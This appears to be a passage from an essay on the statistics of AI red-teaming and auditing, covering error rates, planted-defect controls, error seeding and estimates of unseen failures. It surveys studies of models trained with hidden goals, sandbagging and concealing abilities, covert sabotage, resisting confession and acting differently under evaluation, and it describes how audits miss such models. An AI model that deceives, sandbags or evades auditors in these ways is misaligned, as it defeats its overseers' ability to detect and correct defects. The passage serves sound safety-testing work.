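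A procedure can have a high q₀ because its judge raises false alarms, or because the firm's definition of "acceptable" allows occasional failures and a persistent team usually finds one. The firm therefore has to define both "acceptable" and "defective" before it can use the formula. For example, it might call the assistant defective if some lasting cause makes it send unconfirmed e-mails in more than 0.1% of requests.

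The formula also requires each campaign to have an independent chance of finding the defect. Suppose the firm's red teams all miss the same one in ten defects because none of them tries threads in foreign languages. No number of clean campaigns by these teams can divide the odds by more than ten, but the formula with 0.9 and 0.1 would divide them by 59,000 after five.

### A clean benchmark against a single failure

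Kaur also calculates when a benchmark with no failures is stronger evidence than a single failure. For a fixed benchmark, each independent prompt counts as one run. The table compares two hypothesized failure rates, one half the other, after 520 prompts.

| Higher of the two rates | Evidence from no failures | Evidence from exactly one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.7 to 1 for the lower rate | 6.8 to 1 for the lower rate |
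| 0.133% | 1.4 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.4 to 1 for the higher rate |
| 0.1% | 1.3 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.5 to 1 for the higher rate |
| 0.01% | 1.03 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.9 to 1 for the higher rate |

The two results carry equal evidence at a failure rate of about 0.133%, or one in 750. At higher rates, the clean benchmark is stronger evidence because failures that common would probably have appeared in it. At lower rates, it is weak evidence because a clean result was likely under either hypothesis. The rate at which the two are equal is roughly ln 2 divided by the number of prompts in the benchmark, so a benchmark ten times as large lowers it to a tenth.

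The amount of evidence needed depends on how bad each mistake would be. If releasing a defective system is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the firm starts from even odds, the evidence has to divide the odds of a defect by 100. If a defective system fails on 1% of prompts and an acceptable one on 0.5%, this takes 915 prompts without a failure. If the rates are 0.01% and 0.005%, it takes 92,097. Three independent clean campaigns would divide the odds by 729 if each had a 0.9 chance of finding nothing in an acceptable system and a 0.1 chance in a defective one. Kaur concludes that for rare failures, testers should look for procedures that discriminate better rather than larger benchmarks.

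The comparison is less favourable to campaigns than it looks, because the prompts test a claim about how often failures occur, while the campaigns test whether the system has the kind of defect that sets q₁. The paper is also a single-author preprint from APIsec Research Labs, which is part of a security firm. Readers can check its formulas by hand, but Kaur states that 0.9, 0.1 and 0.85 are illustrations, and the argument for campaigns depends on the actual rates.

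### Measuring the two rates

To estimate q₁, testers need a positive control, a system known to have the defect. The firm could remove the confirmation check from some copies of the assistant, make others treat quoted text as the user's instructions, and mix them with sound copies. Red teams would test the copies without knowing which were defective. The share of defective copies in which they report a failure estimates q₁, and the share of sound copies in which they report one estimates q₀. Kaur writes that AI laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their procedures succeed against them.

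A handful of controls is too few to estimate precisely how much a clean campaign lowers the odds of a defect. Suppose the teams report failures in nine of ten defective copies and one of ten sound ones. The best estimate is that a clean campaign divides the odds by nine. But the 95% intervals run from 55% to 99.7% for q₁ and from 0.3% to 45% for q₀. If q₁ is at the bottom of its interval and q₀ is at the top, a clean campaign divides the odds by only 1.2. With 100 copies of each kind and the same proportions, the same calculation gives 4.7. Few firms could pay for 200 human campaigns, so precise estimates are realistic mainly for automated red teams.

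The controls themselves need checking, because a planted behaviour may be too weak to count as a defect. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) used models from AuditBench, a public collection of language models with planted behaviours. To qualify, a model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. Only seven of 13 models qualified. If a red team finds nothing in one of the other six, counting that as a missed detection could make the estimate of q₁ too low.

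Sound copies are just as necessary. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an auditing model read other models' answers and had to describe each model's hidden quirk or conclude that it had none. When the prompt forbade the tested model to deny having a goal, the auditor rarely concluded that a model without a quirk had none. Such a procedure could have a high detection rate and still be useless for deciding whether a model has a quirk.

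Even well-tested controls can give too high a value for q₁, because a planted defect may be easier to find than one that arose by accident. Kaur adds that a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being evaluated, which would make the procedure less likely to find its defects than the reference model's. The same doubt applies when an auditor rejects the auditor's null and passes the assistant.

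### How many defects remain?

Firms can also use planted defects to estimate how many genuine ones a search has missed, a method called error seeding. Suppose the developers plant 20 defects in a test copy of the assistant, and the red team finds 14 of them (70%) along with seven genuine defects. If genuine defects are equally hard to find, the seven are also about 70% of the total, so there are about ten genuine defects and about three are still undiscovered.

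With only 20 planted defects, the detection rate could plausibly be from 46% to 88%, so between about one and eight genuine defects would remain unfound. That range would be wider if it also allowed for chance in how many genuine defects the team found.

The assumption of equal difficulty matters more. If the team finds genuine defects half as often as planted ones, its detection rate for them is 35%, and the seven it found imply a total of 20, with 13 remaining. Developers tend to plant the kinds of defect they can imagine, which are also the kinds that red teams look for. The firm can reduce this bias by basing the planted defects on past incidents and having somebody outside the red team choose them, but some bias will remain because the planted defects can't include kinds that nobody has thought of.

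### What auditing games have measured

AI researchers have begun to measure detection rates in auditing games, in which one team plants a hidden property in a model and another tries to find it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues introduced a game with a model trained to have a hidden goal. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an AI agent identified this goal 13% of the time under realistic conditions. The agent could talk to the model, analyse data and examine the model's internal workings, but it tended to fixate on early hypotheses. Running many copies in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Even if the agent never raised a false alarm, a single run that found nothing would reduce the odds of a hidden goal by only 13%, and a combined run that found nothing would reduce them by 42%.

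Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built the larger collection of 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation. Their auditing agent investigated each model 16 times, and a run counted as a success if any of the agent's ten guesses was right. With ordinary chat, 35.5% of runs succeeded. The best additional tool, which had a second model write many varied openings for the tested model to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

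Results varied widely around these averages. With the best tool, the agent succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions of it. The gains were modest on models that had learned from example conversations, and largely disappeared when those models had also received the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing. The tool also affected which behaviours the agent found. With ordinary chat, it identified a behaviour concerning animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs and excessive deference to users in 17. When it could read summaries of conversations from another automated auditor, those figures were 37 and 41. A detection rate therefore applies only to a particular procedure and kind of defect, and a firm that measures q₁ on one kind can't assume the same value for another. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so these success rates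 can't be used to estimate q₀.

Some games include harmless models to measure false alarms. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave a team of experts five models, two of which concealed their abilities during tests. After 160 person-hours, the experts had classified one of the five correctly. They missed one of the two concealing models and flagged all three harmless ones. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly. Five models are too few to estimate a detection rate, as Taylor and colleagues point out, but the result is a clear reason not to treat hours of expert work as a measure of power.

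Anthropic had more success with an easier problem, detecting sabotage by models that had not been trained to hide it. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage the company's work and added two harmless models. A researcher working with an automated auditing agent classified all five correctly within two hours. The agent's own summaries and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear examples of sabotage by the other two, but averaging in the scores of thousands of other transcripts obscured them. Detecting all three saboteurs is consistent with a true detection rate as low as 37%, and the result applies only to models that make no effort to conceal what they do.

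In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) gave 25 human auditors the full records of AI safety experiments, 10 sound and 12 with planted flaws. The auditors had 90 minutes of working time per record, help from AI models and permission to run experiments. They scored 0.59 at telling flawed records from sound ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At one threshold of suspicion, they flagged 51% of the flawed records and 31% of the sound ones. At those rates, an audit that flags nothing would multiply the odds of a flaw by 0.49/0.69, or 0.71, lowering a 50% probability of a flaw to 42%.

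Finding a specific flaw was harder. The human auditors fully identified planted flaws in 17% of their opportunities. The best AI model on this measure, Claude Fable 5.1, did so in 32%, although it could not run experiments. It scored 0.73 at telling flawed records from sound ones. Shenoy and colleagues think the best models probably identify flaws more often than people do, but their 95% intervals for the difference include zero.

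The human results also show why repeated audits add less than the formula suggests. Auditors had an average of 4.7 chances to find each of the 33 flaws. If every flaw had been equally easy to find, the auditors together should have fully identified nearly 60% of them, but they fully identified only 42%, and no human auditor even partly identified 16. In one record, four of five auditors fully identified one major flaw, but all five missed two others. A different kind of auditor may help more than another of the same kind, since the model GPT-5.6 Sol fully identified two flaws that every human had missed.

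### Kinds of failure that nobody has seen

Another approach uses the failures that testers have already found to estimate how likely they are to meet a new kind. Ecologists face the same problem when they want to know whether the next animal they catch will belong to a species they haven't seen. The Good–Turing estimate of that probability, published by the statistician I. J. Good in 1953, is

f₁/n,

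where n is the number of random draws and f₁ the number of species seen exactly once. To see why this works, imagine setting aside one of the n draws at random. The probability that its species does not appear among the others is f₁/n, so that is how often a draw was new compared with all the rest.

Suppose 2,000 random requests to the assistant produce 14 failures of six different kinds, three of which occur only once. The estimated probability that the next request produces a new kind of failure is 3/2,000, or 0.15%. At 200,000 requests a month, that would be 300 requests producing kinds of failure the test didn't find. The Chao1 estimator uses the same counts to estimate how many kinds exist, by adding f₁²/(2f₂) to the number seen, where f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and f₂ the number seen exactly twice. If one kind occurred twice, the estimate is 6 + 9/2 = 10.5, so four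 or five kinds remain unseen. If two kinds had occurred twice, only about two would remain, so counts this small don't support a firm conclusion.

The answer also depends on how failures are grouped into kinds. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applied the Good–Turing estimate to short pieces of text grouped by the words they shared. With the finest grouping, nearly every piece was its own kind, and the estimated probability of something new stayed near 100%. A firm that describes each failure in great detail will likewise conclude that it has yet to find most kinds of failure.

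Software engineers use these estimates in fuzzing, which tests software automatically with large numbers of generated inputs. Böhme's *STADS* (2018) treats each input as a draw and, for example, each path through the program's code as a species. It then uses the probability that the next input reveals something new to measure the risk that remains if testing stops.

But many fuzzers are adaptive. When an input reaches a new path, the fuzzer keeps it and generates variations on it. A neighbouring path that the fuzzer would previously have reached once in a million inputs might now come up once in a thousand. An estimate based on the earlier inputs, which almost never reached that path, is therefore too low for later inputs. *STADS* examines how large this bias is and how to correct it. The reliability of such estimators was still an open question in 2025, when *Assessing Reliability of Statistical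 Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* proposed testing them on artificial programs with known answers.

A human red team can distort the estimate even more, because the statistic would then mostly measure the team's habits. The first campaign of 400 probes found one kind of failure nine times and three others once each, so f₁/n is 3/400, or 0.75%. If the team had reproduced each of those three failures with one more probe, f₁ and the estimate would have dropped to zero, although the team would have explored nothing new. If it had moved on after every find, each kind would have counted once and the estimate would have been higher.

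*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a correction for testers who know their selection probabilities. The correction weights each new failure as in importance sampling, and the weights must have a fixed upper limit.

Li and colleagues use a betting method like the one for adaptive audits, which lets testers stop at any time. Suppose a tester samples directly from use and wants to show that the probability of a new kind of failure is below 1%. With the largest bet the method allows, every session without a new kind multiplies her money by 1.01, and every session with one multiplies it by 0.01. New kinds are common at the start, so she spreads her money over many possible starting points. The evidence from earlier sessions remains valid because the probability she is trying to bound can only fall as she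 discovers more kinds.

Li and colleagues tried the method on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, whose failures a language model had sorted into 538 kinds. The method needed an average of 3,045 sessions to show that the probability of a new kind of failure was below 10%. The upper bound held throughout the test in 97.3% of 1,000 repetitions, slightly above the guaranteed 95%. A limit of 10% is far too loose for unconfirmed e-mails, and a tighter one would take more sessions. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that the bound ignores severity, so a very rare but disastrous failure can remain undiscovered even when the bound is low. Like other weighted estimates, the method can't use prompts that red-teamers write by hand.

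### Hours without a finding

When a search finds nothing, firms sometimes report the effort spent, such as 1,000 hours of expert work. If each hour had the same independent chance of success, the rule of three would put an upper limit of about 0.3% on that chance, and the same team would need at least 333 hours on average to find a failure. In practice, experts try their best ideas first and often repeat them in later hours, so a newcomer with a different idea might succeed on the first day.

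A red team's effort can only bound what similar attackers would achieve. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) states this condition explicitly for fuzzing, where the residual risk is the probability that an attacker with similar or fewer resources, using a fuzzer that is no more efficient, makes a discovery.

We can calculate the effect of a stronger attacker under the same assumption of equal hours. Let x be the probability that 1,000 hours of searching find nothing. The probability that the firm's search finds nothing and an attacker's equally long search then succeeds is x(1 − x), which is at most 25%. If attackers spend ten times as many hours, or spend the same 1,000 hours but work ten times as fast, the probability becomes x(1 − x¹⁰), which can be as high as 72%. A clean search therefore loses value as attack tools improve, even if the system stays the same. The firm can measure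 this loss by giving a red team the new tools and having it search for the planted defects that earlier teams missed.

The system usually changes too. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind each conclusion, and that the conclusion expire automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. A clean result for the office assistant should state the version tested, its connected tools, the red team's methods and the hours spent. It would expire when the firm connects a new tool or attackers gain a much better method. But Singh (2026) shows in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that no test made before approval can bound the failures of a system or attacker whose behaviour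 changes afterwards.
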